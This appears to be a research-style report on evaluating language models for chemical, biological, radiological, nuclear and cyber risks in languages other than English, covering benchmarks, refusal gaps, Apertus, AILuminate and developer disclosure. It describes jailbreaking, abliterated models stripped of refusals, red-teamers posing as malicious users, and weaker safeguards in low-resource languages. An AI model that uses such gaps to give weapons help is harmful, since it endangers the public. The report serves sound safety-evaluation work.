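# Testing language models for CBRN and advanced cyber capabilities in languages other than English

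## What do these tests measure, and why could language matter?

The large AI developers test new language models before release to see whether they could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or carry out a serious cyberattack. Several governments have set up institutes that run similar tests. Nearly all the published tests are in English, but people who might misuse a model write in many other languages. The quality of a model's answers and how often it refuses can both change with the language of the request, so testing a model in English doesn't establish how it behaves in Hindi, Swahili or Chinese.

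CBRN is short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; CBRNE adds high-yield explosives. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines the four by how they cause harm. Chemical weapons use toxic substances that act on the body's chemistry. Biological weapons use living organisms, or toxins that come from them, to cause disease, death or contamination. Radiological weapons work through ionising radiation or contamination, and nuclear weapons release the energy of fission or fusion.

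Advanced cyber capability means the ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an intruder into a system, or to carry out an attack with many steps. A model can know facts about security without having this ability. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the statement that ransomware is a type of malware as an example of harmless general knowledge.

### Capability, safeguards and uplift

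A claim that a model is dangerous in a field such as chemistry can rest on any of three measurements, which may give different results. A tutoring program for school algebra is a harmless example of how they differ.

A capability evaluation measures what a model knows or can do when it tries to answer. Testers would give the tutor a hundred equations and count the correct solutions. In dangerous domains, they want to find the most a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a guide from an industry body of AI developers, therefore places these tests before the developer adds safety measures and allows testers to train the model further or give it tools. Researchers outside the companies can come close to this with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. They use an "abliterated" copy, from which someone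 has removed the tendency to refuse.

A safeguard evaluation measures whether the model, or the filters around it, withholds harmful help. Suppose the school has told the tutor not to hand out finished solutions during an exam. Testers ask for them anyway, first plainly and then with a jailbreak (an input meant to get past the refusal), and count how often the tutor gives one. The count doesn't measure whether the solutions are correct. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint exercise in ten languages, assessed whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.

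Uplift is how much better a person does with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Suppose one class revises with an AI tutor and another with a textbook and a search engine. The second class's marks are the baseline, and the uplift is how much higher the first class scores. Even if the tutor can solve every equation, it gives no uplift if the textbook class does just as well.

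### How developers test, and what hangs on the results

Question sets are the easiest format to repeat across models. The WMDP benchmark of Li and colleagues has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which academics and consultants wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. Publishing questions about the most hazardous knowledge would help attackers, so the benchmark covers precursors to that knowledge, closely related topics and components of it. The score is therefore a proxy, and a low score is more informative than a high one. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the steps in the right order. Translation makes low scores less informative, because a low score in Igbo may only mean that the model could not understand the question.

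Open answers reveal more than multiple-choice answers but take more work to grade. In Gupta and colleagues' study, at least two technical and two operational experts marked each stage of every attack plan for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. The experts did not know which plans came from people with access to a model. Other projects use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers.

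Developers can test cyber capability by watching a model carry out tasks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent (a model that plans and uses tools over many steps) has to solve a security puzzle in an isolated environment. In a cyber range, which is a simulated network, the agent must complete a sequence of such tasks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that developers equip their agents differently, which makes scores hard to compare. It also notes that solutions to public puzzles may have been in the training data and that a range may have no defenders.

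Only a human trial measures uplift directly. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, recruited 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science and had them plan attacks in fictional scenarios. One group had a pre-release model from the start, another had only ordinary internet search, and a third began with search and then revised its plans with the model. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and span at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. The results show that a capable model doesn't necessarily provide material uplift. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the domain, which passed the study's bar in all four domains, but material uplift appeared only in the radiological domain. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so even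 this trial relied on expert opinion about what would have worked.

Developers use such results in release decisions through safety frameworks, which state in advance which capabilities would call for more testing or stronger protection. The big developers' cyber thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum compared in January 2026, mostly describe a model that either lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or runs a whole attack without human intervention. OpenAI's "High" level, for example, covers a model that automates end-to-end operations against reasonably hardened targets. No single test can establish whether a model has crossed such a threshold, and developers are supposed to weigh several together. In the Amazon case, the radiological finding led to additional safety training and an updated content filter. The model then fell below the threshold when the test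 was repeated, and broader release followed. A danger that appears only in another language would not have entered this process unless someone had tested for it.

### Three ways language can change a result

Researchers sort languages by how much digital text exists in them. High-resource languages, such as English, Chinese and French, have a lot of text, while low-resource languages have little for models to train on. A low-resource language can still have many speakers. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, put Hausa, Igbo, Javanese and Urdu in this group. The label is also only a rough guide to how much of a language a particular model was trained on. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, grouped languages by their share of a large public web collection and noted that the amount of each language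 in the models' own training data is unknown.

A multilingual evaluation tests a model in more than one human language, often using items translated from English. A multicultural evaluation also varies the local context, such as laws, institutions, customs and likely attackers. For example, testers who translate a question about American tax returns into Japanese have a multilingual test, which becomes multicultural if they also rewrite the question around the Japanese tax office.

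One reason language can change a result is that the model understands or reasons less well in some languages. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with long role-play prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. When the models did not refuse, Llama's answers scored 73 out of 100 for harmfulness in English and 51 in other languages, and Qwen's scored 73 and 55. The paper attributes the lower scores to weaker competence rather than safer behaviour. Part of the drop may be an artefact, since a fixed length limit cut off more of the non-English answers.

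Knowledge can have the opposite effect, because some technical material exists mainly in one language and a model may bring it up more readily when asked in that language. A harmless example would be a repair manual, with no English edition, for a tractor sold only in India. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) warns that English-only tests may therefore understate what a model can do. It gives no measurement of the effect, so this is the least documented of the three routes. More knowledge in the answer would also not always mean more uplift, because a local user might find the same manual with a search engine.

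Finally, language could affect whether a model refuses a request or a filter blocks it. Developers do most of their safety training in English and a few other high-resource languages, and what a model learns there may carry over poorly to languages with less text available. Shen and colleagues measured this gap in Llama 2, an early open-weight model from Meta. Before safety training, the model gave harmful answers at nearly the same rate in high-resource languages (77.4%) and low-resource ones (80.4%). In Meta's safety-trained version, the rate fell much further in high-resource languages (to 35.6%) than in low-resource ones (to 57.0%).

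*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that the models it examined refused harmful requests less often in lower-resource languages, even though their internal activity still separated harmful from harmless requests, though less strongly. This suggests that the drop in refusals has a cause other than a failure to recognise harmful requests. Safeguards do not always weaken outside English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 were least safe in English.

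A deployed product adds filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and these can also work less well in some languages. The Frontier Model Forum says it is unclear whether failures outside English come from the model, the filters or both, and recommends testing the bare model and the finished product separately.

### Why one number misleads

Because the three routes can have opposing effects, neither a refusal rate nor a capability score alone measures the danger in a given language. The chance that a harmful request yields usable help is the chance that the model answers, multiplied by the chance that an answer, if given, is good enough to use. This table illustrates the calculation with invented numbers.

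| | Chance of an answer | Chance that the answer is good enough | Chance of usable harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.012 |
| Language A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| Language B | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.008 |

The model gives fewer usable answers in language B than in English, 8 per thousand requests compared with 12, even though it refuses far less often in B. If every request without an answer is a refusal, it refuses 98% of requests in English and 60% in B, so it answers twenty times as often in B. Hardly any of those answers are usable, but a test that measured only refusals would make B look like the most worrying language.

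A thousand requests in language A yield 60 usable answers, five times as many as in English. The model's answers in A are good enough only half as often, but the safeguards fail ten times as often. A tester who had only the capability score might wrongly conclude that A needs no separate attention. Averaging over the three languages does not help much, because the mean is about 0.027 usable answers per request, while anyone who can write in A, or has a translation program that can, gets 0.06.

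The calculation does not measure uplift because it leaves out the baseline. It also simplifies the second column, which covers only the answers a model gives. A capability test usually removes refusals, so it also covers requests that the deployed model would have refused. If those requests are harder or easier than the rest, the test score will differ from the column's figure.

Nawal and colleagues gave ten models harmful requests, not specific to CBRN, each with a link to a web page that would help. They recorded how often a model fetched the page and how often it then wrote a harmful answer. Four small open-weight models behaved somewhat like the model in language A. They fetched the page in 62% of cases in English and 92% in the lower-resource languages, while the share of harmful answers after fetching fell from 64% to 53%. Multiplying these averages gives a harmful answer for roughly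 40% of requests in English and just under half in the lower-resource languages. In four commercial models, fetching rose from 39% to 71%, and harmful answers after fetching also rose, from 47% to 61%. The invented example assumes that quality drops as safeguards weaken, so it may understate the risk for stronger models.

Even the chance of an answer is hard to measure, because a response without harmful content is not always a refusal. The model may have misunderstood the request or written something unusable. When Nawal and colleagues audited such responses from the small models, which had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, 40.0% were genuine refusals and 51.5% were language failures. Zhang and colleagues ran a comparable check on the Grok family of commercial models and put incomprehension at only 2.2%. The size of the problem evidently depends on the model, and a refusal rate published without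 such a check could reflect either refusals or language failures.

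## How much of the testing is done in English?

More than three-quarters of the papers on language-model safety at the main language-technology conferences deal only with English. The best-known benchmarks for CBRN and cyber risks are also in English, and few have official translations. Developers' own tests matter most for release decisions, but it is hardest to find out which languages these tests use because developers publish only part of their testing.

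### Research papers

For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) surveyed papers from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for language technology. They searched abstracts from 2020 to 2024 for the word "safe" or "safety" and went through nearly 300 papers by hand. About 28% were unrelated to language model safety. For the rest, they recorded the topic and the languages, checking the underlying datasets if a paper didn't name its language. Their yearly counts are below, with shares calculated from them.

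| Year | Papers on English only | Papers on another language or several | Share of the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 15% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 24% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 23% |
| All years | 169 | 49 | 22% |

Yong and colleagues describe a widening gap between English-only work and work beyond English, which grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. But both groups grew more than fourfold between 2023 and 2024, so the share of work beyond English stayed just under a quarter. The first three years have too few papers to show a trend in that share.

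That share overstates how much attention any single language gets. English appears in nearly ten times as many papers as Chinese, the second most common language. Chinese, Arabic and Spanish mostly appear in papers that cover many languages at once, and Afrikaans appears only in a paper that covers about 30 languages. A study that broad can show that a model does worse in Afrikaans, but it has little room to examine why.

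The survey also shows that researchers treat English as the default. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never mention which language they studied, while every paper on another language names it. If a safety paper doesn't name a language, its tests were therefore probably in English.

These counts don't measure CBRN or cyber testing directly, because the survey has no category for weapons or cyberattacks. It sorts papers into topics such as jailbreaks, toxicity and bias, privacy and policy. English-only papers outnumber multilingual ones in every topic, and the gap is largest for jailbreaks and for alignment, the work of training models to behave as intended. Tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests would probably fall under one of those two. The survey may also understate how much English dominates the wider field, since Yong and colleagues chose ACL venues because they considered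 them more linguistically diverse than the big machine-learning conferences.

A second review, *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* by Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), covered only work beyond English. They searched Google Scholar by keyword in May 2025 and found about 2,500 papers. They stopped screening at the tenth page of results, after two pages in a row had yielded nothing new, and kept 43 papers. They added 19 from the references of an earlier review and 10 from an AI search tool. After removing duplicates, they read 68 studies in full and included 43 of them, which appeared between June 2021 and June 2025.

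Because of this design, the review can't show what share of all testing is in English. For that share, it cites the earlier review by Röttger and colleagues (2025), in which 78.5% of the safety datasets were exclusively in English. This is close to the 78% in the ACL survey, which counted papers rather than datasets.

Krasnodębska and colleagues describe the remaining fifth or so. The datasets in their review cover 111 languages, but very unevenly. Chinese appears in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog appear in one each. Nearly 90% of the datasets include at least one language from the group with the most digital text, and fewer than 8% include one from the group with almost none. These figures are approximate. The researchers say they left out papers on a single language, yet ten of the datasets they count cover only one.

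Much of this material was also first written in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues name eight studies that relied solely on automatic translation of existing benchmarks or tasks, and ten that built their benchmarks by hand. A dataset in twelve languages may therefore be a single set of English questions in translation. Krasnodębska and colleagues warn that translated prompts often shift in meaning, contain grammatical errors or make little sense in the local culture.

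This literature rarely covers weapons of mass destruction. Toxicity is the most common topic, and the broad taxonomy that the review proposes has no CBRN entry. The closest is a subcategory for illegal substances and weapons, which groups firearms and explosives with illegal drugs, tobacco and underage drinking. Hacking shares a subcategory with phishing and pirated software. If a multilingual dataset contained a few questions about chemical weapons, readers could not tell from a score for the whole subcategory how a model handled them.

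In its July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum describes evaluations and public benchmarks for CBRN and advanced cyber capabilities as "especially concentrated in English", but gives no count to support this. The claim is still some evidence of a gap, since the Forum's members are the companies that run many of these tests and have little to gain from admitting one. The Forum also says that existing multilingual efforts concentrate on harms such as toxicity, hate speech and child safety, which fits the academic review's findings.

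Both surveys probably missed some work published in other languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues searched with English keywords, and ACL papers are nearly all in English. Tests that a Chinese ministry or a Korean institute reported only in its own language would be unlikely to appear in either survey, so the share of testing done in English could be somewhat lower than these figures suggest.

### The main benchmarks

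WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry by Li and colleagues, is the easiest dangerous-knowledge benchmark to reuse because its questions are public. Developers run it to get a rough measure of hazardous knowledge, and researchers also use it to check unlearning, which is training that tries to remove particular knowledge from a model. The only official version is in English, so a low score after unlearning shows that the model fails the questions in English but not whether the knowledge would resurface in Turkish.

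Apertus is a family of open models from the Swiss universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. Broad language coverage is one of the project's founding goals, and the first version was trained on text in over 1,000 languages. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists every benchmark the team ran and the number of languages in each. These are some of the entries.

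| Benchmark | What it measures | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks | 1 |
| HarmBench | Response to harmful requests | 1 |
| PolygloToxicityPrompts | Toxic text | 7 |
| Aya Redteaming | Response to harmful requests | 8 |
| Global-MMLU | General academic knowledge | 15 |
| INCLUDE | Regional and exam knowledge | 44 or 45, depending on the version |

The list has fifteen entries under multilingual and cultural tests, and thirteen of them use more than one language. Only two of the fifteen entries under safety and alignment do, and neither is specifically about weapons or cyberattacks. Although the team cares a great deal about languages and has the software to test in dozens of them, it measured weapons-related knowledge with a benchmark in only one language.

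The larger Apertus model scored 77.2% on MMLU, a standard set of academic questions in English, and 66.6% on Global-MMLU, averaged over fifteen languages. Part of the difference arises because the model could reason step by step only in the English test, but the scores still show that general knowledge does not carry over completely between languages. The same model scored 56.9% on WMDP, where guessing among four options would give about 25%, but there is no WMDP score in other languages to compare this with.

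The report also shows how easily a WMDP score can mislead. In the tables for the base models, Xu and colleagues average WMDP with tests of bias, toxicity and cultural knowledge and label higher scores as better. A higher score means a safer model on the bias and toxicity tests but the reverse on WMDP, so a model could raise its average by becoming more hazardous.

WMDP is typical of the field. The table below covers seven well-known benchmarks for CBRN and cyber capability.

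| Benchmark | What it tests | Who made it | Language | Official translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Knowledge of biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, with university researchers (mostly US) | English | None known |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Troubleshooting of laboratory work with viruses | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, with academic partners (mostly US) | English | None known |
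| LAB-Bench | Practical skills for biology research | FutureHouse (US) | English | None known |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Igor Ivanov, a single researcher | English | None known |
| Cybench | Capture-the-flag tasks | Stanford University (US) | English | None known |
| CyberSecEval | A suite that includes insecure code and help with attacks | Meta (US) | English | Machine translation of some parts |
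| CyberGym | Reproducing known vulnerabilities in real software | University of California, Berkeley (US) | English | None known |

The translated material in CyberSecEval includes its test of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a text are meant to take over the model. This test measures robustness, so it provides little evidence of whether a model can attack a system when asked to in another language. Some cyber question sets exist in other languages, including SecBench, which has questions in Chinese and English.

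Anyone can make an unofficial translation of a public benchmark that has no official one. Running WMDP through a translation program would take an afternoon. But two teams that did this for Hindi would end up with different tests, and a gap between their scores could come from the models or from the translations. Translation also doesn't solve the problem of leaked questions. The Frontier Model Forum points out that if the English questions were in a model's training data, a translated version may be compromised too, and that such leaks are harder to detect across languages.

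The two halves of the table also differ in how much of each test is English prose. A virology question is almost entirely prose, and a translator would have to render it precisely, including the technical terms. In a Cybench or CyberGym task, the instructions are short and the agent mostly reads code, error messages and program output, so translating the instructions would leave most of the task in English. Language plausibly matters less for these tests, but that is a guess about how agents behave and needs its own experiment.

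### What developers disclose

Large developers usually publish a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards, before they release the model. Yong and colleagues looked at top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers. Of the 24 models with a system card, 20 had wide multilingual support. Only five of the cards described safety training and red-teaming (attacks by testers) in more than one language. The count dates from the first half of 2025 and covers safety in general, so the figure for CBRN and cyber testing could be lower.

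OpenAI's recent system cards describe in detail which dangers the company assessed. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has separate headings for the tests behind its "High" and "Critical" biological thresholds and for those behind its "Critical" cyber threshold, but none of these headings mentions a language. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the nine sections before the one on dangerous capabilities cover jailbreaks, images, users under 18, health advice, hallucinations and other topics. They have no heading for multilingual results either, so the card's structure gives no sign that OpenAI reported such results under general safety instead.

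Headings are weak evidence, since a card may name a language in the text beneath them. The names of the tests offer another clue. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a life sciences model and lists its biology tests, which include an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, from LAB-Bench, and a multi-select test of virology troubleshooting. The original ProtocolQA is in English, so OpenAI's version is too unless the company translated it. In other tests, the model predicts how proteins or viruses behave. Results on these may depend less on the language of the prompt than results on a test where the model has to read a procedure and explain what went wrong.

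Anthropic also relies on at least one of the English benchmarks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 uses VCT in assessing CB-1, the company's label for capabilities related to making known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers novel weapons. The executive summary of Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places that model at CB-1 and below CB-2, and says it matched or beat two earlier Claude models on every cyber test in the card. The paragraphs reporting these results don't name a test language, though a summary would be unlikely to include one.

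Some of Anthropic's evidence comes from people working with the model, so the participants' language matters too. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes results from an exercise in which teams worked on scientific scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. The quoted passages don't include the language in which anyone worked. If everyone worked in English, the result would be weak evidence about a team that reads and writes mainly in Russian, since both the model's answers and what the team could do without the model could differ.

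Google publishes at greater length. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi writes that the model came with a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report, but complains that many scores came without enough information to tell what they meant. The language of a test is a small but necessary part of that information. For example, a refusal rate of 99% is hard to interpret without knowing whether it covers thirty languages or only English.

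Reporting which languages were tested takes little space. Xu and colleagues used one sentence to name the five languages in which they manually tested Apertus for CBRNE and other harms.

### What private testing hides

The Frontier Model Forum says that keeping CBRN and advanced cyber evaluations private is increasingly standard, with good reason, because published questions could help an attacker or end up in training data. Testing in more languages makes the questions harder to keep private, because each additional translator, translation service or annotation platform could leak them. Export-control law can also restrict who may handle the technical content and in which country, so a developer may not be allowed to send its questions to a qualified native speaker abroad.

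Secrecy covers results as well as questions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on the scope of redaction, so the public cannot see everything even in the company's explanation of its risk assessment. Outside testers work under similar constraints and have little time. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, received access on 26 October for the biology assessment described in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It delivered preliminary findings four days later and its final report on 13 November. Repeating every test in ten languages on that schedule would be hard even with the translations ready.

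The SecureBio case also shows that testing can lead to a fix. With the product's separate filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests from a benchmark about evading biological screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. Testers would probably have missed a similar weakness that appeared only in Vietnamese unless they had also tested in Vietnamese, and the public would have no way of knowing whether they had.

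When a developer publishes nothing about languages, it may have tested only in English, tested in twenty languages and found no difference worth reporting, or found a serious gap, fixed it and kept the details to itself. The habit that Yong and colleagues found in academic papers makes English-only testing the best guess, but companies may not behave like academic researchers. Even a developer that reports good general knowledge in fifteen languages, or low toxicity in seven, has given no evidence about CBRN or cyber testing in any of them.

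I think the argument for saying nothing about languages applies only to some details. The argument is that a list of tested languages also reveals the untested ones, and an attacker might start with those.

Withholding the list of tested languages offers little protection, because an attacker can try a request in another language in a few seconds with a free translation program. Detailed scores are more sensitive, because they would show where an attempt is most likely to succeed. The Frontier Model Forum recommends breaking results down by language and agreeing on common disclosure rules, under which developers would publish their methods and aggregate results but keep the sensitive questions private. A developer worried about revealing its weakest language could still publish how many languages it tested and how far the worst score fell below the English one, without naming the language.

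## Which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests exist in other languages?

The most notable public projects are Apertus and AILuminate. The Swiss team behind Apertus questioned its models by hand in five languages, testing both capability and safeguards. AILuminate, an industry benchmark available in English and French and as a trial version in Chinese, counts how often a chatbot gives unacceptable answers about CBRNE weapons. General safety sets in Chinese, Japanese and other languages may also contain weapons questions, but their broad categories make it hard to tell how many. None of these tests involves human participants, so they don't measure uplift.

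### The Apertus tests

Before deciding whether to release Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues tested every release candidate by hand. They used English, three languages widely spoken in Switzerland (German, French and Italian) and Serbian in Cyrillic script. They chose Serbian because it is a low-resource language with a different alphabet and a notable number of speakers there.

The testers measured capability by questioning abliterated copies of the model, so that refusals would not mask its abilities. They tested the safeguards by questioning the ordinary version while posing as a malicious user who pretends to have a harmless interest. They did this over many turns and several conversations, which is closer to a determined person's behavior than a single blunt request would be.

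Xu and colleagues assume a moderately sophisticated attacker who asks the model how to make a weapon at home. This scenario excludes an attacker with access to a university laboratory. They left out biological weapons because making them requires specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons because the components are hard to obtain and assemble. They write that such tests matter for frontier models but are not a primary concern for a medium-sized open-weight one. The tests therefore cover chemical, radiological and explosive weapons at most, although their heading names all five types. The report's summary table marks CBRNE as "evaluated", but marks several other risks whose tests also have gaps as only "partially evaluated".

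The abliterated copies produced realistic-looking recipes, but none contained enough information to build a weapon at home or added anything to what is already on the web. Xu and colleagues attribute this to "concept collapse", apparently meaning that the model merges separate ideas. Answers varied across languages, and the model refused less often in Serbian. These differences did not change the team's overall judgement that the models were safe to release.

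That reasoning is sound, but it depends entirely on the capability finding. If a copy with no refusals can't provide useful help, weaker refusals in Serbian do little harm. Refusals also protect less in an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can remove them. However, a more knowledgeable successor with the same weakness in Serbian could do more harm.

Xu and colleagues compared the model's answers with the results of a shallow web search. The model did no better than the search, which is reassuring because a shallow search is an easy baseline to beat. However, they don't say which language they searched in. Someone who reads only Serbian may find less online than someone who reads English, so the same answer could help the Serbian reader more.

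Serbian also stood out in tests unrelated to weapons. In the other four languages, the models consistently warned users about harmful health advice and almost always rejected a false claim that a real person had faced a lawsuit. They did neither as reliably in Serbian. Poorer knowledge or comprehension could explain these failures just as well as weaker safety training. The drop could be larger in languages such as Hausa or Igbo, which have far less digital text than Serbian.

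The appendix on these tests doesn't give the number of prompts, or the refusal rates or scores for any language, so the lower refusal in Serbian could mean a few extra answers or almost no refusals.

The team also gave Spiez Laboratory, part of the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection, early access to evaluate CBRNE capabilities independently. This is unusual for a university project, and it brought in expertise that few model developers have. The appendix summarises the outside cyber testers' findings but does not include Spiez's findings or the languages it used.

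### AILuminate

MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs benchmarks for the AI industry, developed AILuminate with the AI Verify Foundation of Singapore. One of the benchmark's twelve hazard categories is "Indiscriminate Weapons (CBRNE)". Under the standard in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), an answer is a violation if it enables, encourages or endorses the creation of such a weapon. An answer may describe these weapons or give general facts too indirect to act on, but it may not go beyond common knowledge, for example by turning publicly available facts into a plan.

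AILuminate measures safeguards. It counts a workable recipe, a worthless recipe, and an answer that encourages the user without any technical content as one violation each.

AILuminate has a practice set and a confidential official set, each with 12,000 prompts, including 1,000 on CBRNE. MLCommons gives the same overall size, more than 24,000 prompts, for every language, so the French version should have about 2,000 CBRNE prompts. The prompts imitate a user who asks directly and one who knows a little about getting around safety rules, but not an expert attacker. AILuminate provides numbers that the Apertus tests lack, but every test is a single question and answer, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would eventually comply in a longer conversation.

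Ghosh and colleagues required the prompts to be spread evenly across the hazards and the two kinds of user, but they mention no such rule for types of weapon. A set's 1,000 CBRNE prompts could therefore include 200 about nuclear weapons or only a handful.

For the other languages, the companies that supplied the prompts could write them in English and translate them, or start from another language. They could also combine machine translation with human revision. Fifteen volunteers then checked 30 to 50 prompts each for realism across English, French, Hindi and Chinese, for a total of at most 750 checks. This is less than 1% of all the prompts if all four sets are full-sized. The underlying standard also follows American cultural norms.

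MLCommons commissioned some prompts from people with local knowledge. Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, wrote 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes, with help from social workers, psychologists and journalists. Culture matters for both hazards, but the project did not cover CBRNE.

#### How the grading works

A group of language models judges whether each answer violates the standard. MLCommons trained some of these models on sample answers, each labeled by majority vote of three people. It keeps secret which models it uses so that developers can't tune their products to them. Ghosh and colleagues designed the group to miss as few violations as possible, so it also flags many acceptable answers, and absolute violation rates are probably too high.

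MLCommons grades systems mostly by comparing them with a reference. For each hazard, the reference is the worse score of the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system is "Very Good" if it has at most half the reference's violations, "Good" up to 1.5 times the reference, "Fair" up to three times and "Poor" beyond that. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit, set at violations in 0.1% of answers.

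The reference differs between language versions, so the same grade can represent very different behaviour. MLCommons prints the limits in its reports on individual systems, and the reference rates follow from those limits. The figures below come from *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 1.0 En Us Official Default* for English, *French (France) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)* for French and *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble* for Chinese.

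| Version | Reference rate of CBRNE violations | "Very Good" up to | "Good" up to | "Fair" up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, official | about 24% | 12.2% | 36.6% | 73.2% |
| French, official | about 30% | 15.1% | 45.2% | 90.3% |
| Simplified Chinese, trial | about 60% | 29.8% | 89.5% | 100% |

A chatbot that gave violating answers to 80% of the CBRNE prompts in each language would be graded "Poor" on CBRNE in English, "Fair" in French and "Good" in Chinese. No system can be graded "Poor" on CBRNE in the Chinese version, because three times the reference rate is more than 100%. Comparing languages therefore requires the percentages behind the grades.

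The table doesn't establish that small models are two and a half times as unsafe in Chinese as in English, because the two reference models may differ between versions and the judges may be stricter in one language than in the other. The Chinese figures also come from an earlier trial version that uses practice prompts. The English page still has unfilled template text, so its numbers also warrant some caution.

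In all three versions, the reference rate is higher for CBRNE than for any other hazard. In French it is about 30%, compared with about 10% for hate. This may be because small models handle weapons prompts worst or because the judges grade them most strictly. The overall grade is a poor measure of how a system handles CBRNE prompts, because they make up only a twelfth of the total. A system that failed on 30% of CBRNE prompts and on no others would have an overall violation rate of 2.5%.

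#### Which versions exist

The French version has few published results. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists three systems for it: Mistral Large with an output filter, graded "Very Good" overall, and two small open-weight models, Gemma 2 9B and Phi 3.5 Mini, both graded "Good". The page describes the test as English, evidently a leftover from the original version.

The Chinese trial covers more systems but is less useful to outsiders because the systems are anonymous. A second MLCommons page, titled *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, gives overall grades for fifteen systems, all documented as fully supporting Chinese. Three are "Very Good", ten "Good" and two "Fair". MLCommons withholds the names because the benchmark is unfinished, so a company can't use the grades to choose a chatbot for Chinese users.

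Versions of MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark in other languages have taken longer than planned. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reported in December 2024 that French, Chinese and Hindi versions were due in early 2025. The French version came out on 11 February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). According to an announcement on Business Wire, Chinese and Hindi would then follow later that year. The main MLCommons page on the benchmark now lists Chinese among the available versions, but further down describes both Chinese and Hindi as in development. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* calls the Chinese benchmark "limited". A separate AILuminate benchmark for jailbreaks is in English only, with Chinese and Hindi attacks in development.

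MLCommons is also researching Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese, but for a different kind of test, in which the user sends an image with a written question. MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) reports that there were more than 7,000 such prompts from four locales in March 2026, and that a first release to researchers was planned for that summer. Regional partners write and check the prompts and translate each English one into at least one local language. They also aim to include examples first written in local dialects.

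MLCommons is adapting all twelve AILuminate hazards to each region, which is a better method than translating an American set, though it may add little on CBRN. Weapons are formally in scope, but MLCommons has not said how many prompts cover them. The examples it describes are everyday ones, such as whether a clock is a suitable retirement gift for a Chinese colleague, or whether the liquid in an unfamiliar bottle is safe to drink.

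### General safety sets

Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. They measure safeguards by testing whether a model gives harmful answers. MultiJail has 315 harmful requests in English, with human translations into nine other languages. XSafety has 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages, covering 14 kinds of safety problem, none specific to CBRN. LinguaSafe has about 45,000 items in twelve languages, some translated and some originally written in the target language.

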